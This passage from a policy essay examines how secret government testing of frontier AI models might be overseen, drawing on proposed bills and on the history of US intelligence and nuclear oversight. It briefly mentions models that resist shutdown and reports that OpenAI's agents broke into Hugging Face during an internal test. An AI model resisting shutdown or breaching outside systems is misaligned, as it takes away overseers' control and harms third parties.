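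The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress. It has cleared staff, can demand agency records and can sue to get them. It can't sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and a president might try to put the NSA's model tests in that category. Agencies can also reject its recommendations. It is best at comparing decisions over time, so an audit could show, for example, whether officials approved their friends' companies faster than others.

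Cleared outside experts are the only people on this list who could judge whether the test is any good. But the executive branch can shut them out by refusing them a clearance or deciding they have no need to know. Deeks's model for an expert board is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs from inside the executive branch. Patel calls this kind of oversight "critical" but says the board would need a far larger budget and mandate to cover AI. The board is also fragile. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed three of its members.

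In principle, automatic declassification works without an investigator or a cooperative official. The 2009 order on classification lets officials end secrecy on a set date or after a specified event, and events suit AI better than the ten-year default. For example, a list of partners could be declassified when the model goes on general sale. However, agencies can claim exemptions or extensions, and a president can rewrite the order without Congress, so these rules would be more secure in a statute. Automatic declassification also does not help correct a bad decision while it can still be reversed.

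In most of these cases officials can evade the check by doing nothing. De Mooy proposes that if the reviewers fail to report, someone must notify an inspector general or Congress, and that after repeated failures the program would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. This is probably the most useful item on her list, but Trump created the model review by executive order, so there is no statute to expire. Congress would first have to write the review into law or make its funding depend on the reports.

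### Lending the NSA some outside testers

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an October memo from the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests a smaller change. Her main complaint is that the NSA helps write the secret test and its director also decides which models exceed the threshold, so nobody independent can catch an error that could hold up a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

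She would give the testing to federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit or university-run institutes that do long-term work for the government. Four of them, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the MITRE Corporation's security center, already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The government would write the benchmarks, and one of these centers would run them on an isolated network. The center would then send the Pentagon a classified report that rated the model on each standard as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. When federal agencies buy cloud computing, outside assessors similarly examine the service and an official accepts or rejects the risk.

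The full memo, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of what Congress lets the Pentagon buy from such centers. The memo acknowledges that these are rough guesses. Liu prefers the centers to CAISI, which has too little money to finish reviews in 30 days.

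The centers would be much less independent of the government than of the AI companies, which can't pay them. The Pentagon funds the centers, receives their reports and contains the NSA. A director who overruled them would not have to explain the decision to anyone outside the executive branch. Since the centers are federal contractors, the November order would presumably apply if a committee called their staff to testify. Sending each report to the intelligence committees at the same time as the Pentagon would fix part of this, with few drawbacks.

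Liu's second proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology take public comments and then publish criteria for trusted partners. An applicant would have to show that it serves critical infrastructure, can protect the model, will log its use and will produce a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. Being the developer's customer would not count in its favor. Liu wanted the criteria in place before officials chose anyone, but by October officials had been approving partners for more than three months. Late criteria would still help, because rejected companies could cite them and auditors could check past choices against them. Liu estimates that drafting the criteria would cost $2.5 million.

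### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the main proposals for frontier AI oversight.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Legal footing for CAISI; incident reports from large developers | June draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Public disclosures, independent audits and incident reports | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
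| AI Incident Reporting Act | Fast notice of serious incidents to congressional leaders | Introduced June 25; no reported progress |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power for Homeland Security to order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| American AI Security Act | Mandatory NSA review before release | Introduced November 10; in two House committees |
| Defense authorization act for 2027 | Possible vehicle for any of these | House passed its version; final text unsettled in mid-November |

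The broadest proposal began as a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Under the draft, the Government Accountability Office would study how well agencies are adopting AI and which laws burden it, but would not be asked to examine the secret tests. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the House Science Committee had passed the parts assigned to it but that none had reached the House floor.

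The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It would make developers more open with the public and independent auditors, but it targets the companies' conduct more than the government's. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants to let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have overridden. Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

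Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft. Registered evaluators would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and only a federal judge could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Requiring a judge would prevent an agency from issuing another ninety-minute order, if the ban on agency suspensions also covered export controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators, who would therefore be less independent of the companies than Liu's research centers.

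Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to Deeks's idea of mandatory notice. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, a developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, such as a model that resists shutdown or a theft of weights. In the most serious cases, the department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs. The duty to report begins when a company discovers something, so officials would not have to report their own choice of partners or a decision to delay a release.

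Since October the administration has been building its own incident reporting channel. The Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*) and asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to design the process. The reports go to the executive branch, so without something like Moran's 48-hour rule, Congress may learn about an incident only if the company or the administration decides to tell it.

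The Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Moran, leaves a different gap by excluding incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the Act might not have covered that breach, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with one possible 30-day extension, and would look at chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, which is De Mooy's default to release. Gottheimer thinks private testers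 lack the clearances to replace the government, a gap that Liu's research centers could fill. His bill would give the NSA far more power, which would make the lack of independent checks on its director more serious.

Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October that calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports. She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and could become its chair in January.

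Bills that don't pass by January 3, 2027 die with the current Congress. Any bill passed later also has to survive Trump's veto. The Democrats' new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are short of the two thirds needed to override one, so supporters have good reason to seek a bill that would be hard for him to reject.

The annual defense authorization act is the usual choice. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. The AI provisions with the most momentum in November concerned chip exports to China, not the secrecy of model reviews. In recent years, Congress has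 usually attached the intelligence authorization act, where reporting duties for the NSA would naturally go, to the defense act, so a delay to one could hold up both.

Deeks's Joint Committee on AI wouldn't need the president's signature, because each chamber controls its own committees. The precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for three decades. Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer hasn't taken a position on one. In the House, Lau and colleagues cite reports that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against even a temporary AI panel, because the panel would take subjects away from their own committees.

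## Can legislators check what they may not discuss? The record of intelligence oversight

Most of the checks in the last section end with someone telling a congressional committee a secret its members can't repeat. The project Aschenbrenner proposes would rely on this too, since he wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders and expects the constitutional system to restrain the president. Congress has overseen the intelligence agencies in roughly this way for fifty years.

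The three positions predict different results. If Aschenbrenner is right, a handful of informed legislators should be able to stop a president from abusing a secret program, and telling more of them should mainly add leaks. If the critics of secrecy are right, legislators will learn too little or too late, and abuses will end only after they reach the press. If those who want secrecy under stronger checks are right, committees whose rules give them prompt notice, staff and documents should do well, and those without them badly.

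### Overseers who preferred not to know

Until the mid-1970s, the Senate left oversight of the CIA to two subcommittees, one from Armed Services and one from Appropriations. According to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026), they met rarely, usually with only the chair and the CIA's director in the room, and nobody kept records. Mike Mansfield, a new senator from Montana, proposed a joint oversight committee in 1953. The Senate rejected it in 1956 by 59 votes to 27, with ten of its co-sponsors voting against it. Leverett Saltonstall, who had helped set up the subcommittees, said he knew as much about the CIA as "is wise".

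A review published by the CIA says that the legislators who oversaw the agency in its early years knew how much of its money and staff went to covert action (operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role), and that they supported the growth of such operations. But they often knew nothing about particular ones.

In 1970 President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep Salvador Allende, a Marxist, from becoming president of Chile. The agency paid for propaganda and political pressure, and on a separate track tried to arrange a military coup, but both efforts failed. Snider, in *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, found no sign in the agency's records that it told any of the congressional subcommittees overseeing it about either effort. In April 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, described the first effort to a House subcommittee in closed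 session, but told only its chairman about the coup plot. Congressman Michael Harrington used a House rule to read the transcript and told the press what was in it.

Congress responded that December with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It required the president to sign a written finding that a covert action was important to national security and to give "timely notice" to the six appropriate committees.

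### The Church Committee and the laws that followed

The same month, the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on antiwar activists at home. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, and Frank Church of Idaho led the inquiry. According to the Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the inquiry had a peak staff of 150, interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months. It exposed NSA programs that monitored telegrams and other messages to and from the United States, and an FBI campaign to discredit civil rights and antiwar groups, whose targets included Martin Luther King Jr.

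Snider reports that the committee counted more than 900 major covert action projects and several thousand smaller ones from 1961 to 1975. Three quarters of them had never been reviewed by anyone outside the CIA.

The Church Committee held most of its hearings in secret, yet it published a report on assassination plots that President Ford wanted to keep classified. The committee first took the matter to a closed session of the full Senate, which did not object. According to Snider, no committee had previously claimed the right to publish material that a president wanted to keep classified.

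Legislators could investigate secret agencies well once they had staff, documents and a president who had promised to cooperate. But they started only after a newspaper story, and by then some of the abuses were decades old.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. That raised the number of committees entitled to notice of covert actions to eight, which the CIA considered unworkable. In 1980 Congress limited notice to the two intelligence committees.

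The 1980 law also created the Gang of Eight exception. President Carter had just run two secret operations to get American diplomats out of Iran, and had told no committee until they were over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group next time "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know. He was proposing an alternative to telling no one, although the exception now looks like a way to tell Congress less.

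The next big test was Iran-Contra. Reagan administration officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed profits to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels whose military aid Congress had cut off. In January 1986 Reagan signed a finding on the Iranian sales that told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned about the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* quotes the investigating committees' conclusion that the affair came from individuals who failed to "observe the law", not from gaps in the law itself. Congress still rewrote the rules in 1991, requiring written findings and barring presidents from approving an operation after the fact.

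### What the law requires

Two sections of the US Code contain most of the current rules. One of them, Section 3091 (*General congressional oversight provisions*), requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned, and to report illegal activities promptly. Under the same section, the president does not need the committees' approval to go ahead with an activity.

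Section 3093, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out the procedure for covert actions:

1. The president signs a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy goals and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours.
2. He reports it in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts.
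3. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may report it only to the Gang of Eight, with written reasons. These are the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, plus the majority and minority leaders of each chamber (in the House, the Speaker and the minority leader).
4. The other committee members then learn that a restricted notice exists and get a general description of it.
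5. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to both full committees or give the eight a fresh statement of reasons. He can do this again every 180 days.
6. If he gives nobody advance notice, he must later inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that, oddly, a president who tells eight congressional leaders about a covert action in advance can keep other members out, while one who tells nobody in advance must eventually tell both intelligence committees everything. That later notice must be "timely", a word Congress never defined. In 1991 congressional negotiators thought it meant a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that standard but might rely on the Constitution to wait longer.

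The senators who sponsored the 1980 law expected the eight leaders to decide when their colleagues should be told, but the committees' rules don't seem to specify how. In 2009 the House committee tried to take the decision to limit briefings away from the president. Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for requiring written reasons for limiting a briefing and a 180-day review.

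For sensitive spying that isn't covert action, officials often brief an even smaller group, the "Gang of Four", the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. They do this by custom, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), neither a statute nor the committees' rules provide for it.

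Congress has 535 voting members. The two committees had 36 members between them when Snider wrote, and have a little over 40 today.

| Channel | Members who learn | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Full committees, before or after the action | About 42 | 8 percent |
| Gang of Eight | 8 | 1.5 percent |
| Gang of Four | 4 | 0.7 percent |

Members of Congress outside the intelligence committees vote on the intelligence budget largely on trust. Snider found that almost every floor amendment to restrict a covert action failed unless the relevant intelligence committee supported it, because other members didn't have the committee's information.

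### Warrantless surveillance

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Officials briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees three weeks later. They did not brief the full committees until 2006.

Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a surveillance program on July 17, 2003, and wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he could not consult staff or a lawyer, felt unable to evaluate the program, "much less endorse" it. He locked a copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices, and the surveillance continued.

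Members of Congress disagree about how helpless these classified briefings left them. The Congressional Research Service quotes Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who wrote that members could not take notes or discuss what they had heard with committee colleagues. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the same committee, called this kind of complaint "nuts" and said he had once got a policy changed by going to President Bush. Belonging to the same party as Bush probably helped him.

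Harman also told Bush that the narrow briefings broke the law. The statute's text supports her. The Gang of Eight exception covers findings on covert action, and this program collected intelligence, which the statute's definition of covert action excludes.

The New York Times revealed the program on December 16, 2005, after holding the story for a year at the administration's request. Its sources were current and former officials. Rockefeller released his letter three days later. Inspectors general from five agencies counted 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff up to January 2007, only 17 of which took place before the story broke.

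In 2008 Congress passed a law that permitted much of this surveillance under looser court supervision and protected the phone companies that had helped from lawsuits. Publicity mainly led to a legal basis for the program rather than its end, but the public could at least see who voted for the law.

### Bulk telephone records

Under the same presidential order, the NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls, showing which numbers called each other, when and for how long. In May 2006 the secret surveillance court approved this collection at the government's request under section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and the government persuaded the court that nearly everyone's phone records met that standard.

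Far more legislators could find out this time how the government interpreted section 215. Officials briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees, and before Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, they prepared classified papers for any member to read in a secure room. In 2011, however, the House intelligence committee did not pass the offer on to the rest of the House. Members who knew could vote against renewal, but they couldn't tell voters why. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned in May 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how the government read the law.

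At a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier. Wyden's office asked afterward for a correction, but Clapper did not make one. Committee members who knew about the program could tell that the answer was wrong, but correcting it in public would have disclosed the program.

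On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court order requiring Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked it. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, then apologized to the Senate Intelligence Committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer about whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans.

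Officials had said that the bulk collection of phone records, together with a second program, had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots and activities. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members also concluded that section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorize the program. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

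This case suggests that better-informed committees would not be enough. Dozens of members knew about the program and had staff, yet Congress renewed the law. The board, which had access to classified material, did better because it asked what the program had achieved in each case, but it examined the program only after Snowden's leak. The most important secret was the government's interpretation of a public law. This differs from the unmarked police cars in Thompson's defense of secrecy, because citizens can't approve a rule in advance if officials have secretly changed its meaning.

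### Detention and interrogation

In August 2002 the CIA began using waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning by pouring water over his covered face. In September it told the leaders of the intelligence committees about its new interrogation methods. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked for more information and did not get it. The CIA did not tell the other senators on the committee until September 6, 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program. The Washington Post had reported on the CIA's secret prisons ten months earlier.

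The members who attended the early briefings could do little more than object. In February 2003 Harman wrote to the CIA urging it not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations, but the agency destroyed them in 2005. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi said that briefers had told her in 2002 that the CIA was not using waterboarding. The agency's records suggested that they had described the methods already in use. The two sides had no shared record that could settle the dispute.

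After the CIA's interrogation program became public, Congress passed a bill restricting the agency to the methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it in March 2008. Obama ended the program in January 2009. That March, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate it, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records.

In a summary published in December 2014, the committee concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. At least 26 of the 119 known prisoners had not met the agency's own standard for detention. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but maintained that the program had produced useful intelligence. Republicans on the committee objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers.

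During the inquiry, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using. The director, John Brennan, denied it at first and apologized after his own inspector general confirmed it. The report came almost six years after the program ended, too late to help the prisoners, but in 2015 Congress passed a law limiting interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual.

### Why being told was not enough

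Urgency can explain a short delay, such as Carter's silence while rescuers were in Iran, but not the four years that most committee members waited to hear about surveillance or interrogation. Snider describes a milder example from March 1986, when Reagan approved Stinger antiaircraft missiles for rebels in Afghanistan. Two days after the decision, the CIA's director, William Casey, told only the leaders and staff directors of the two committees. Both committees had already debated the missiles for a year, so this did less harm.

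Members in narrow briefings also had little or no help from staff. Under Hughes-Ryan, briefers usually spoke to a committee's chair, its senior minority member and one or two aides, who could tell nobody else. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called them "established eunuchs" in an interview.

Legislators have more legal freedom to disclose secrets than they use in practice. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for anything they say in floor debate. Senator William Fulbright relied on this in 1970, when he warned the CIA's director that he would expose any operation to upset Chile's election, but the agency went ahead. The Senate committee can also vote to release classified material, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. A member who acts alone, however, risks punishment by colleagues and loss of access, and also informs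 any foreign government that is listening. Given these risks, Wyden only hinted at what he knew.

Committees also depend on the agency for facts. According to the Congressional Research Service, a directive lets each intelligence agency decide which activities, other than covert action, it must report. Even the surveillance court, which could shut down the phone records program, got bad information. In 2009 the NSA admitted to the court that it had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion the court required.

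### What committees have stopped

Senator Dick Clark, a member of the Foreign Relations Committee, had been notified of a covert program to arm two groups in Angola's civil war. He traveled to Africa in August 1975 and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was helping one of them. By December he had persuaded the Senate to cut off the money, and President Ford signed the ban in February 1976. Snider says it was the first time Congress had ended a covert action this way. Clark succeeded partly because he had gathered facts that the CIA had not given him. Four years later, Congress limited the right to be notified of covert actions to the intelligence committees, which excluded Foreign Relations.

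Since then the committees have mostly worked less visibly. When the White House refused to update them on covert aid in Nicaragua, the chair of the House committee, Edward Boland, wrote a furious letter and the White House gave way. In 1984 a Senate staffer went to Pakistan, over strenuous objections from CIA officers, to check whether weapons were reaching the Afghan rebels. Snider, who had worked for the Senate committee and later served as the CIA's inspector general, thinks most administrations back off if a committee still opposes an operation after a full discussion. He adds that this hasn't happened very often. An administration that wants to continue an operation for more than a year needs the committees' help to fund it, and will want their support if things go wrong.

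Other examples suggest that oversight has limits. An article republished by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights finds no evidence that the committees ever stopped or seriously changed the CIA's program to arm Syrian rebels. This may slightly understate their influence, since the Washington Post reported in 2015 that the House committee had voted to cut the program's budget by up to a fifth. During Iran-Contra, the ban on military aid to the contras stopped the CIA from funding them, but officials moved the work to the National Security Council staff in the White House and raised money from arms sales and foreign donors.

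Nobody can count the full record. Operations that a committee quietly killed stay classified, and so do abuses that nobody has found.

The usual reason for telling so few people is the risk of leaks, and Congress did leak in the 1970s. Besides Harrington's disclosure, Colby's closed testimony on Angola reached the New York Times within a day, and someone gave a reporter a House inquiry's secret report. The permanent intelligence committees have leaked less, though they have had lapses. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the Senate committee after showing a reporter an unclassified draft report, and in 2018 the committee's former security director admitted lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. In all three cases discussed above, the main disclosures came from people who worked for the executive branch or its contractors, not from members who had attended the briefings.

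On this evidence, Aschenbrenner's hope that a few informed legislators could restrain a president looks weak. The critics are right about how the large abuses surfaced. Those who want better rules can point to Angola and the interrogation report, where people had independent facts or real access. But both times, the access came after the operation had started.

### Britain's committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee dates from 1994 and gained stronger powers in 2013. Its nine members come from both houses and make up well under 1 percent of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They see secret material, but they have no statutory right to advance notice of operations and mostly examine past ones. Ministers can refuse them information, and the prime minister can remove passages from their reports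 before publication.

In 2007 Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in the American practice of secretly transferring prisoners to other countries. In 2018, with fuller access to records, it reported that British personnel had witnessed mistreatment in 13 cases and, in 232 more, had supplied questions to foreign services that they knew or suspected were mistreating the prisoner. The committee wanted to question officers who had been involved, but the government restricted the witnesses so tightly that the committee ended its inquiry early.

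A prime minister can also control when the committee's reports are published. The committee finished a report on Russian interference in March 2019 and sent the final text to Boris Johnson in October, but it was not published until July 2020, seven months after a general election. In 2025 the committee complained that the Cabinet Office still controlled its staff and budget, even though the committee oversees part of that office.

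Still, the British committee has sometimes told the public about secret powers that the government had not admitted. In March 2015 it disclosed that the agencies held large databases of personal information, mostly about people of no intelligence interest, and it called for a single new law to govern surveillance. Parliament passed one the next year. The committee described the kind of power and left out the operational details, much as De Mooy would do for AI reviews.

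### When companies hold the evidence

The notice rules fit AI poorly. The U.S. Code defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, so testing an American company's model falls outside it. The intelligence committees can claim oversight of the NSA's tests as an intelligence activity, but the agency makes the first judgment about what to report. If the NSA created a new compartment, known as a controlled access program, for the tests, a 2022 provision of the U.S. Code would have required it to tell the committees first. These rules don't cover an email from the National Cyber Director approving a bank as a trusted partner, or an export control order from the Commerce Department, because neither office is an intelligence agency.

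The 180-day review of restricted notices would also be slow for AI. A developer could release two new models in that time, and the president could then renew the restriction.

The CIA's overseers had almost no source of information about its prisons except the agency itself. AI companies have their own test results, engineers and access logs, so they could give Congress a second source. But they might stay quiet, as the phone companies did while they cooperated with the warrantless surveillance. The best-known person to break that silence was Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who in 2006 gave evidence of equipment that copied internet traffic for the NSA.

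A company will probably talk when the government hurts it, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic suspend two models. It has less reason to talk when officials approve its favorite customers or ignore a weak test result. In those cases the agency and the company both want to keep quiet, and the November order on federal contractors gives the company another reason to do so.

Oversight of AI would also depend on private developers. A committee would rely on the NSA to explain a model that the NSA understands partly from what the developer has told it. A senator in Rockefeller's position would need outside experts to judge the NSA's tests. The board that reviewed the phone records program showed that a small independent body can do such work if it can see the evidence. For AI, such a body would need access to the developers' records as well as the government's.

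Congress has had its clearest success by cutting off money, and how well that would work on an AI program depends heavily on who funds it. A state laboratory or a project requiring trillions of public dollars would need new funding from Congress every year. But investors pay for today's frontier models. If Congress refused to fund the NSA's testers, companies would keep training and releasing the models, with fewer people checking them.

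## What nuclear secrecy did to control over nuclear weapons

Congress can refuse to fund a secret program only if it knows the program exists. It funded the atomic bomb when only a handful of its leaders knew about the project.

Nuclear weapons are also the best historical test of whether secrecy must leave decisions to a few people. The United States has guarded its weapon designs since the 1940s, but the number of people with a say over the weapons has changed greatly. In 1944 seven members of Congress knew about the bomb. By the mid-1950s a committee of 18 could block many decisions of the agency that built the weapons. Throughout those years the public believed, not quite correctly, that only the president could order their use.

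### Two billion dollars in the army's budget

According to the Department of Energy, five people made broad policy on uranium from late 1941: Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff George Marshall, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, and Vice President Henry Wallace. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project is true of Wallace's successor, Harry Truman, but not of Wallace. On December 28, 1942, Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the plan Bush sent Roosevelt itemized half a billion dollars, and that the investment eventually exceeded $2 billion.

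At first nobody asked Congress for the money. The War Department used funds it already had, mostly from two headings in its budget, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". By early 1944 it needed more, so Stimson, Marshall and Bush went to see three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. They explained what the weapon could do, and the three agreed without reservation. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, quotes the method that Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, later described:

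1. The War Department told Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it would hide the request.
2. Rayburn told McCormack and Martin.
3. The three told a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had gone into these items with Stimson and Marshall, and that nobody should question them.
4. Everyone else voted on the army's budget as a whole.

Four senators learned about the Manhattan Project separately. According to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, one was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and warned not to tell his staff where he was going. That year's funding request was $800 million. Edmondson read the floor debates on the bill in both chambers and found that nobody asked about the money.

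Pry counts seven leaders who knew about the bomb project among the 531 members of Congress, or 1.3 percent, which is close to the Gang of Eight's share today. But Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, remembered in an interview kept by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that a few members of the appropriations committees also knew what the money was for. Some members were happy not to know. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked his committee for a billion dollars without explanation, and that the committee asked only whether a billion would be enough.

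### Turning the investigators away

In 1941 Senator Truman began leading a committee that looked for waste and corruption in defense contracts. In June 1943 its staff began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building the Hanford works to make plutonium. Groves had Stimson telephone Truman. Truman told Stimson that if the plant had a specific purpose and Stimson thought it all right, "that's all I need to know". According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he dropped the inquiry on the understanding that Stimson took full responsibility.

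Truman learned what the plant was for when he became president. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on April 25, 1945, less than 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Congressman Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee that funded the army, was harder to put off. He inspected military sites at his own expense, and he became suspicious when officials wouldn't let him see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told Stimson that about 120,000 people worked on the project. He wrote that members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents and growing restless because they could find out nothing officially.

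Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee, in closed session, to let him move more money into "Expediting Production". He said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and refused to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Engel did, and on February 24 Patterson and Groves went to meet him. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself. He also thought Engel had been indiscreet to dictate a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

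The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the following Wednesday, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion" tour the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues visited Oak Ridge that spring. Groves later wrote that the visitors were impressed enough to ask whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

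Engel got in because he could embarrass the War Department on the House floor. The leaders who knew about the bomb had promised to stop others from asking questions, so that was left to Engel, who could ask only about roads and housing. Neither he nor those leaders had any part in deciding how to use the weapon. The Interim Committee, which Stimson set up to advise Truman on that decision, included no sitting member of Congress.

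Some of this secrecy was necessary, since the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) traces the secrecy back to physicists such as Leo Szilard, who urged colleagues to stop publishing even before the government took an interest. But Robert Norris reports in his biography of Groves that the general had other aims for his security system. One was to keep knowledge from people who might interfere with the work, and he gave Congress as an example. Groves was more successful at keeping the work from such people than at keeping out Soviet spies.

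### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After Hiroshima the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the program much as it was, under a powerful new commission. When a congressman asked Groves at a hearing in October 1945 whether the bill left Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", Groves said yes.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the nuclear weapons program under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the program. Scholars often call the Joint Committee the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested it as a model for overseeing intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* examined how it had worked.

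The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" about its activities. The Joint Committee had other powers that made this requirement effective. Congress later used the same words for the intelligence committees, with much weaker results.

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Intelligence committees today |
|---|---|---|
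| Before a decision takes effect | Several kinds of decision had to wait while the committee considered them | Usually notice before a covert action starts, with no waiting period and no veto |
| Writing laws | One committee for both chambers, with control of every bill on atomic energy | One committee in each chamber |
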